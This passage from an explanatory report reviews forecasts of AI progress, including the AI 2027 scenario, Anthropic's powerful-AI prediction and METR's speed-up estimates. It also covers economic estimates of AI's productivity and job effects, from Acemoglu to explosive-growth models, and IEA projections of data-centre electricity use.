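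As a made-up example, suppose the forecasters believed that AI made programmers 20% faster in early 2025 and expected 50% a year later, but the true figures were 5% and 25%. The real gain would be 20 points, two-thirds of the 30 they forecast. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 20%, it would be only 5 points, or 17% of the forecast gain.

The scores for company revenue and valuation averaged 80%. Revenue by itself was ahead of the scenario when the group graded it, and further ahead by the time of the reply. As in the AI Digest survey, revenue grew faster than people who expected rapid progress had forecast.

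*Checking in on AI-2027*, another assessment from the autumn of 2025, put progress about one month behind the story and judged its predictions for mid-2025 largely correct. An analysis that autumn from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the lag at about four months. Six months at 65% of the pace would leave progress about two months behind, so the three assessments are fairly close. All three cover the period in which the story is least unusual, because its boldest claim, that research by AI will make AI progress several times faster, concerns 2027.

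### Evidence on the feedback loop

Faster programming speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also need ideas and the computing power to test them, and more engineering doesn't directly supply either. Redwood Research estimates that making a company's engineers ten times as productive might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Its analyst still expects a large acceleration, but only once AI can do nearly all of the research work.

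Early reports showed modest gains. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that Claude made them 20–40% faster, although it was probably already writing most of the code they committed. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judges that this did not happen on time, and considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure of how much more useful work gets done.

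METR estimates that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had about doubled by October 2026, and that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. This is stronger evidence that the loop has started. If AI progress in general sped up by the same amount, AI would have raised the overall rate to 1.8 times normal. In the AI 2027 model, this corresponds to algorithmic research running 2.6 times as fast as normal, which is past the model's halfway value of 1.87.

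That figure is very uncertain because METR's plausible range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. Applying the same 80% share to both ends of that range gives a research multiplier of about 1.5 to 4.2. On the curve Lifland intended, a multiplier of 1.5 comes a little over a third of the way from early 2025 to a superhuman coder, and 4.2 comes about four-fifths of the way. A single speed-up also doesn't show that the loop will keep strengthening. That depends on whether AI's growing contribution outpaces the diminishing returns that Lifland had to add to his model.

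### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, a month before AI 2027 was published, Anthropic made a forecast almost as bold. In a post accompanying its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, carry out tasks of days or weeks on their own, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

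Redwood Research points out that the submission itself made a weaker claim, that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The first wording suggests a probability above 50%, while this one is compatible with 25%. Anthropic also gave no intermediate milestones that would have let outsiders check the forecast early.

Redwood's analyst therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then, partly by compressing the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its original length.

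| Date | Speed of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | full automation | all or nearly all |

AI progress stayed close to this path for a while on one measure. Redwood roughly estimates the length of real engineering tasks that AI can do inside a company by halving METR's time horizon. By that rule, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 becomes 6 hours, nearly a working day. Progress in the first months of the year was also faster than the sceptical forecast, in which the analyst expected METR's trend to reach only 16 hours by the end of 2026.

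By the autumn, the path required agents that usually complete projects of many months. That October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. These tasks come from a different company and include more than engineering, but those differences are far too small to explain a gap between hours and months. Powerful AI by early 2027 would now require a much sharper acceleration than the one METR found at Anthropic.

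The forecast has not yet failed. Redwood Research would count it as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do AI research without human help, or take over most remote office and scientific work. In late 2025 its analyst gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, because that would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough of a kind that happens about once a decade. Even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, the analyst thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027, because the remaining research skills could take another one to four years.

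## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and jobs

An AI system that can do a job changes the economy only after employers adopt it and reorganise work around it. Sarma and colleagues therefore divide the process into three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed once widely used products include it. Society begins to transform once AI measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale.

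Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Governments need to watch both capabilities and economic effects. Sarma and colleagues tie safety measures to capabilities because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. They think labour and education policy can follow measured economic effects because these leave more time to adjust.

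### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of the economy add up:

productivity gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. The estimate multiplies two figures based on earlier studies, the share of output affected and the average cost saving. About 20% of American work, measured by wages, consists of tasks that language models could affect. Acemoglu assumes that automation will pay for itself within ten years on 23% of those tasks, which amounts to 4.6% of output. Two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer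 service, suggest an average labour saving of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

The arithmetic is simple, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the inputs.

| Share of output affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
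|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| 20% (every exposed task) | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

Doubling both inputs quadruples the result. The weakest input is the 23% of exposed tasks assumed to be worth automating, because, as Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, it comes from a study of computer vision. A firm that wants a camera system to inspect its products may have to pay for most of the development itself. Developers of a language model can spread the cost over millions of users, so a much larger share of the exposed tasks could be worth automating.

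The 27% saving was measured on models available in about 2022 and 2023. Acemoglu thinks it may be too high for later uses, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%. But he assumes the technology stays near its early level for a decade, even though developers are spending heavily to improve it.

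Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, using different inputs, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

The formula also omits gains from faster research, because it measures only how much cheaper existing tasks become. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the paper's biggest flaw and argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Although this is a claim about what could happen, a paper about AI's whole effect on the economy needs to justify leaving it out.

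### Goldman Sachs: a quarter of all tasks

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs published a far higher estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used a database of tasks in more than 900 American occupations and judged that AI could perform 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Reviewing a budget, for example, is level 4, and studying international tax law is level 6. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of current work tasks in the United States.

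They then assumed that AI would displace about 7% of workers, most of whom would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. Many others would keep their jobs and get more done. For the size of that gain, the economists relied on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, in which worker productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. (Firms that adopt a technology early may be better run anyway, so some of that gain may not be due to AI.)

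Goldman estimates that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work), or about 16% over ten years. As a rough check, if AI did a quarter of all work at no cost and people spent the freed time on the rest, output per hour would rise by a third, about twice Goldman's estimate.

Acemoglu and Goldman start from nearly the same share of work exposed to AI, 20% and 25%. Their forecasts differ mainly because Acemoglu counts fewer than a quarter of the exposed tasks and a modest saving on each, whereas Goldman assumes that firms eventually use AI throughout the exposed work and redeploy the time they save. The two totals also measure slightly different things, because giving workers more equipment raises labour productivity but not total factor productivity.

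The Goldman estimate ranges from a gain of 0.3 points a year, if AI handles only level 2 tasks such as following a standard blueprint, to 2.9 points if it reaches level 6. If adoption takes 30 years instead of ten, the yearly gain is a third as large. Hatzius and colleagues left the effect out of their baseline economic forecasts because they were unsure about both AI's abilities and the timing.

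News reports of the headline number often omitted that its ten-year period begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The 2023 report gave no date for that. *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, a later Goldman Sachs forecast, is easier to check. It predicts a measurable effect on US output from 2027 and a 0.4-percentage-point boost to growth by 2034.

### Growth of 30% a year

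Some models predict far larger effects. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous maximum. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years.

Their main argument concerns which inputs an economy can expand by investing. With Y as output, A as the level of technology and K as capital:

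Y = A × K^β

Research raises A, but with diminishing returns. One measure of these returns, estimated from American data, is about 0.32. If β plus this number exceeds 1, doubling investment eventually more than doubles output. The extra output funds still more investment, so the growth rate keeps rising.

In today's economy, β is only about 0.3, because machines need workers and investment can't produce more workers. The sum is then 0.62, and growth does not explode. If AI can replace people at most or all tasks, computers become a workforce that investment can expand. β is then close to 1, and any value above 0.68 is enough for growth to explode.

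Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any improvement in technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. With c as the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and s as the share of output that the economy saves, the condition is:

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate c at about $15,000, based on one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and the price of computer chips. That requires a savings rate of about 20%, which many countries reach. But if matching a person takes ten times as much computation, c rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Cheaper chips would lower the required savings rate. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much computation it takes to match a person, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

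They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against high confidence because they are using their models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Regulation is one of the obstacles they take most seriously.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the same feedback in more detail. In the model, investment in AI automates more tasks, automation raises output, and the higher output pays for more investment. Users choose their own assumptions, such as how much computing power full automation would need, so the model is better suited to comparing scenarios than to producing a single forecast. It treats computing power and algorithms as the only inputs to AI progress, leaving out the supply of data.

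The three estimates differ mainly in how much human work they assume AI will replace.

| Estimate | Work that AI takes over | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of output, with a 14.4% saving | 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Hatzius and colleagues | A quarter of American work tasks | About 1.5 points of extra growth a year for ten years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all tasks | More than 30% growth a year |

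### Bottlenecks

The gap between a quarter of tasks and all tasks is so important because tasks depend on one another. A building firm with instant, free architectural drawings still has to wait for the electricians. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output. With σ as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, they calculate that output is multiplied by:

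[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive programming would raise output by only about 2%. If AI became infinitely productive at all work that people can do on a computer, roughly a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

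The formula keeps the output of every other task fixed, which makes the gains look small. If the workers and equipment freed by AI could all move to the remaining two-thirds of the economy, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and total output would rise by nearly 80% instead of less than 20%. The true figure would probably lie in between, because workers can't immediately move to jobs that need different skills, such as from accounting to electrical work.

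Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, including in research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and growth in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

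The same model can therefore produce either a barely noticeable change or explosive growth. In the slow version, a path where every task can eventually be automated and a path where 3% of tasks stay human forever look almost the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation and slows down on the other path. Economic statistics from the next few decades could not distinguish the two, much as early data cannot distinguish an exponential from an S-curve.

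These numbers come from a preliminary draft. The economists asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". The dates depend on those answers, but the general point about bottlenecks doesn't. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

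### Why adoption can take decades

Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Factory productivity rose two to four decades after American manufacturers first adopted it, according to studies that Sarma and colleagues review. At first, many factory owners just replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

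Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products and adapt to them. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. Tests of the model do not show whether the product is useful. On this view, if benchmark scores doubled, hospitals and insurers would not necessarily change their procedures twice as fast.

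AI may still spread faster than electricity did, because buildings that already have the internet need no new wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that capable AI systems could help deploy themselves. But most of electricity's gains came from reorganising workplaces, and a large number of users doesn't mean that workplaces have reorganised around AI.

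Goldman's economists use the same history to support their higher estimate. Productivity boomed about 20 years after both the electric motor and the personal computer, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted the technology. Each boom added about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which matches their estimate for AI. Electrification is therefore evidence for both a long delay and a large effect afterward. Two past technologies are too few to show that a third will follow the same schedule.

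### Projecting present skills

Erdil objects to low estimates for a different reason, arguing that economists keep assuming future AI will be a better version of present AI. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer must write rules for every situation when they assessed which jobs computers could take over. Machine learning soon made that assumption wrong. In the late 2010s, the popular book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology for cheap predictions, shortly before language models began to write essays and code. Erdil considers Acemoglu's calculation the latest example, since it estimates the value of today's language models and leaves out whatever AI learns to do over the following ten years.

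A 2016 table of AI's abilities supports his point. It does not list programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, which people considered central by 2025. Anyone who estimated AI's value in 2016 by adding up the tasks in that table would have missed most of what companies now sell.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it cannot do at all, he would start from the brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation and data is enough to do them. Developers can already match the brain's estimated computation and, for most tasks, its data, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

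To estimate when they might find one, Erdil assumes that the search will take between the computation already spent and 10^45 operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over each tenfold increase. If about 10^30 operations have been spent, 15 such increases remain. A thousandfold rise by 2030 would cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then suggests that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

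This calculation also depends on an arbitrary choice, since nothing in the evidence favours an even spread. Erdil shows convincingly that lists of present skills go out of date, but he doesn't show that reasoning from the brain has a better record. His main example of someone who used that method is Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast of human-level AI for 2029 has not yet resolved. A new ability also has to be deployed before it affects output.

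### The radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because machine learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He mistakenly based a forecast about a whole job on rapid progress in one ability, image recognition.

The number of radiologists employed by American hospitals has grown. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400, 55% more than in 2016. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and average pay was about $520,000, 48% above its 2015 level, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told the Times that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

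Radiologists also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other doctors. A 2012 study that Mousa cites found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work without taking any of their time, the same radiologists could handle about 56% more patients. A hospital with a fixed number of patients would need 36% fewer radiologists, which would be a severe cut but would not end the profession. If cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order 56% more, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

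In practice AI has not taken over even the 36%. Many programs detect only one kind of abnormality, do worse on images from unfamiliar hospitals and still need a doctor to take legal responsibility. Those limits could disappear, so the employment figures do not prove that radiologists' jobs are safe. They do show that Hinton's forecast also needed estimates of how much of the job the ability covers, how quickly hospitals may use it, and how demand responds when the work gets cheaper.

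### Adoption, productivity and young workers

Surveys give very different estimates of how many firms use AI, depending on the question. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau asked a narrower question, and its sample includes many very small businesses.

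Goldman forecast in 2023 that a ten-year boom would begin once half of firms had adopted AI. Firms have already passed that point according to the executives' answers, but were far below it in 2025 according to the Census figures. The forecast cannot be tested until someone specifies what counts as adoption.

More than 80% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than a third of the gain Goldman's rate implies for the same period, but more than double Acemoglu's estimate for a decade. Expectations are weak evidence, though, particularly from executives who had mostly seen no effect so far.

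National productivity statistics are too noisy to show which forecast is right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but only 1.9% from the same quarter a year earlier. A gain of less than 0.07% a year, as Acemoglu forecasts, would be too small to detect in such figures. An extra 1.5 points a year would show up within several years, but economists would still have to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

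Some of the strongest evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The study compared workers within the same firms, so a downturn at particular companies cannot easily explain the gap.

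The timing is harder to explain, because the decline began around the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates were also rising sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which may have hurt junior programmers most. The Budget Lab at Yale examined the whole labour market in October 2025 and found that the mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, although AI users saved about 3% of their working time.

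These findings can all be true. Young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose many jobs without changing the national totals. The Danish results also describe workers already in the occupations, whereas an employer who wants fewer junior staff may stop hiring. But the American gap does not by itself show that AI caused the decline. It is also weak evidence about total productivity, and is compatible with both Acemoglu's and Goldman's estimates.

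AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected in 2025, but revenue measures how much customers spend on AI rather than how much more they produce with it. The easiest way to test Acemoglu's forecast is to measure its inputs again, namely the share of tasks firms find worth automating and how much they save with newer models. A large increase in either would suggest that his 0.66% estimate is too low, long before the ten years are over.

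Today's ordinary growth rates are not evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast, which applies only once AI can replace people across most of the economy. They are more of a problem for the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, which starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate in 2025, and requires more than 6% by 2030.

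## Forecasts of data-centre electricity use

Data centres, which house the servers behind AI and other online services, use electricity from the day they open, so AI can raise electricity demand long before its effects appear in productivity statistics. Forecasters have been projecting computing's share of electricity demand since the 1990s, and their best-known early mistake was a large overestimate.

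### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in Forbes called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". They estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal, according to the text reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999). They also thought it reasonable to project that half of the American grid would be powering the digital economy within ten years. NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials, cites this projection as an example of past forecasting errors.

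The article summarised a longer paper for the Greening Earth Society, a group with coal-industry funding. According to RMI, the energy institute co-founded by Amory Lovins, the paper put the Internet's share of US electricity use at 8% in 1998 and forecast 50% for 2008. Lovins disputed the figures. The forecast implies that the share would grow by 20% a year, which is fast but not absurd for a new technology.

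Mills's starting figure was much less accurate than his growth rate. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data, which cut his total for current use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. Growing at 20% a year, 1% becomes about 6% after ten years, not 50%. According to the figure NASEO quotes, data centres accounted for about 2% in 2010. The two shares don't cover quite the same equipment, but most of the error clearly came from the starting figure and the rest from the growth rate.

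In 1995, Koomey's group forecast how much electricity office equipment in commercial buildings would use in 2000. The forecast was accurate to within 15%, according to the laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. The group attributed the difference to more people than expected leaving their computers and printers on at night. All US office equipment, whether or not it was online, used about 2% of the country's electricity.

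The 8% figure continued to circulate for some time after the rebuttal. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* looked for its origin and traced every source back to Huber and Mills. The articles repeating the figure were therefore not independent estimates.

### Six times the computing, 6% more electricity

In February 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues published *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* in Science, partly to correct what its abstract calls "oft-cited yet simplistic analyses". They estimated that computing in the world's data centres grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, to about 6.5 times its 2010 level, according to *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (Hölzle, 2020) on Google's blog. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) describes the increase as "more than six-fold". Electricity use rose by only 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh,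 or billion kilowatt-hours), according to Data Center Knowledge.

"Computing" here means compute instances, a count of the applications running on servers, so the 550% increase does not measure growth in calculations. The count grew by about 26% a year, but electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year, which almost exactly offset the growth. If electricity use had grown as fast as the number of instances, data centres would have needed about 1,250 TWh in 2018, six times their estimated actual use.

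Better chips, which did more work per watt, were one reason. Another was virtualisation, which lets one server do the work of several by running their programs side by side. The saving comes from the power that a server draws even when it has nothing to do. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report from the IEA, calculate a server's power as:

P = P_idle + u × (P_max − P_idle)

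Here u is the share of the server's capacity in use. Suppose a hypothetical server draws 200 watts when idle and 400 at full load. Five of these servers, each 10% busy, together draw 1,100 watts, while one that is 50% busy does the same work on 300 watts.

The third saving came from more efficient buildings. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.6, every watt of computing requires another 0.6 watts for cooling and other overheads. Moving the same servers to a building with a PUE of 1.2 cuts total electricity use by a quarter. Companies did this on a large scale in the 2010s, when they moved from their own server rooms to the "hyperscale" centres of cloud providers such as Google and Amazon.

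Masanet's team did not expect data-centre electricity use to stay flat without effort. Tasoff (2020) reports in *The World's Data Plan* that the team warned industry and government against complacency.

### How the flat line broke

If data-centre electricity use had continued to grow by 6% every eight years after 2018, it would have reached about 216 TWh in 2025. The IEA's estimate for that year is 485 TWh. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, after growth of 12% a year over the previous five years.

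Some of the savings that had kept electricity use flat could not continue at the same rate. A company can move its programs out of an inefficient server room only once, and a PUE can't fall below 1. Hyperscale centres averaged 1.13 in 2025, so perfect cooling and power supplies would save them at most another 12%.

At the same time, developers began to fill data centres with accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's projections imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, up from about 100 TWh the year before. On those figures, they accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh of growth, and electricity use in all other data centres grew by only about 6%. The slow growth of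 the 2010s had partly continued in those other centres, but AI-focused centres had become large enough to raise the overall growth rate.

The best AI chips gained 30–40% in performance per watt each year, and Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. But usage grew faster than efficiency, and it shifted towards tasks such as generating video or having an agent work through a problem in many steps, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

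Short answers account for little of data centres' electricity use. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. The planned capacity must therefore be for other uses, such as training, video or agents, but no AI company that has disclosed its energy per query has also published a breakdown by use. A forecaster who multiplied queries by energy per query, much as Huber and Mills multiplied megabytes by coal burned per megabyte, would now greatly underestimate electricity use.

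The break looks sharper with some estimates than with others, because most of these totals come from models. *How much energy do data centers use?* gives estimates for 2020 ranging from 196 TWh, by Masanet's group, to 400 TWh, by the German researcher Ralph Hintemann. Its author, who had helped review 258 published estimates, considered only these two groups' global models credible. Compared with the IEA's 415 TWh for 2024, Masanet's figure suggests that demand doubled in four years, while Hintemann's suggests almost no growth. Neither comparison is sound, because each mixes results from different models. The IEA's growth rate of 12% a year is safer because it comes from a single model. Even the reported total of 110 TWh for the four largest cloud companies in 2024 is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to work out Amazon's share from its water use.

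### Simple continuations to 2030

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 can be extrapolated linearly or exponentially. Electricity use rose by 70 TWh between those years, and the same increase each year would bring the total to 835 TWh in 2030. That rise was about 17%, and growth at the same rate would bring the 2030 total to about 1,060 TWh.

| Rule, starting from 485 TWh in 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|
| Add 70 TWh a year | 835 TWh |
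| Grow 12% a year, the average for the five years to 2024 | 855 TWh |
| The IEA's central projection | 945 TWh |
| Grow 17% a year | 1,060 TWh |
| AI-focused centres grow 50% a year, all others 6% | about 1,600 TWh |

The agency's figure lies between the linear and exponential extrapolations. It implies that electricity use will rise by an average of 92 TWh a year, which is more than the most recent increase, and grow by about 14% a year, which is slower than the most recent growth rate.

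The bottom row extrapolates the two kinds of data centre separately. When a total has a fast-growing part and a slow-growing part, extending each at its own rate always gives a higher forecast than extending the total, because the fast-growing part makes up more and more of the whole. Whether 1,600 TWh is credible depends on whether companies could build enough AI servers. In 2030 alone, AI-focused centres would have to add about 380 TWh, which would take about 70 GW of new AI servers at the average load and PUE that the IEA assumes for that year. The IEA expects companies to be adding around 20 GW a year by then.

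### From chip shipments to terawatt-hours

The IEA does not fit a curve to past totals. It adapts a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed over two decades, and starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. Market-research firms supply the figures, including projections for about five years ahead. From the shipments and the typical lifetime of a server, the model works out how many machines are running, and the formula for server power gives their consumption. The model then adds storage and network equipment, multiplies by PUE, and sums the results over three types of data centre:

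E = Σ (E_servers + E_storage + E_network) × PUE

The types of data centre are companies' own server rooms, shared buildings that rent out space or services, and hyperscale centres. In 2025 their equipment used 352 TWh and the average PUE was 1.38, which gives a total of about 485 TWh. In the central projection for 2030, the equipment uses 732 TWh, slightly more than twice as much, and PUE falls to 1.29, which gives a total of 945 TWh. If PUE stayed at 1.38, the total would be about 1,010 TWh. A reader who doubts that PUE will fall that far can change it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with a curve fitted to past totals.

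Spencer and Singh left the central projection unchanged from 2025, even though the largest technology companies planned to raise their investment by about 75% in 2026, because they judged that shortages of memory, chips, power equipment and grid connections would hold back construction. Analysts estimate that makers of the specialised fast memory used in accelerators can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. Delivery takes two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

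The agency runs its model with four sets of assumptions:

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and suppliers overcome the shortages | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | Central projection | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, with leaner models and equipment | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weaker investment and local obstacles | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

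The agency assigns no probabilities to these scenarios and calls the 2035 figures exploratory. The Headwinds figure for 2030 is almost the same as the linear projection of 835 TWh. The exponential projection of 1,060 TWh is above even the Lift-Off figure, so in the agency's view one more doubling at the current pace would require more equipment than suppliers are likely to deliver.

The range for 2030 looks too narrow. It runs from 12% below the central figure to 7% above it, while credible estimates of what data centres had already used in 2020 differed by a factor of two. The range also changed considerably between editions. In the 2025 edition, consumption in the Lift-Off Case tripled to about 1,250 TWh by 2030, and the top of the range was about a fifth lower in the 2026 edition. The bottom of the 2035 range rose from about 700 TWh, where the Headwinds Case levelled off in the 2025 edition,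 to 942 TWh in the 2026 edition. Another passage in the 2026 report still gives the old 2035 range of 700 to 1,700 TWh.

Building a forecast from components doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the IEA's solar outlooks showed. The server projections come from an industry that may itself be extending recent trends, and if memory makers expand faster than expected, the central figure will be too low. The agency has already raised its projection slightly. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh for 2030 based on existing and announced policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the agency supplemented the shipment data by tracking the construction of 93 large AI data centres by satellite.

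Satellite images are useful because announced projects are a poor guide to what gets built. In Texas, the queue of large users asking for a grid connection, most of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. That is nearly three times the highest demand the state's grid has met, and twice the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025. Some requests are speculative, and the grid operator will probably never have to connect many of them. A forecast based on the whole queue would repeat the error of 1999 on a larger scale by starting from an inflated figure instead of a measured one.

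The total for 2026 will provide little evidence about which projection is right, because the projections for that year differ by much less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The straight line gives 555 TWh, the exponential 567, and growth at the Base Case's average rate 554. Shipments of accelerators are a better early test. In the Base Case they grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. A year or two of growth well above that rate would be a reason to raise the forecast before the extra electricity use appears in any total.

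## Scenario sets built by governments and institutes

The IEA's four cases for data centres come from one model. Nobody has a comparable model that combines AI's effects on jobs, security and relations between states, so governments and research institutes write sets of scenarios. They choose a few things they can't predict, combine their possible outcomes in different ways and describe the world that each combination would produce by a date such as 2030.

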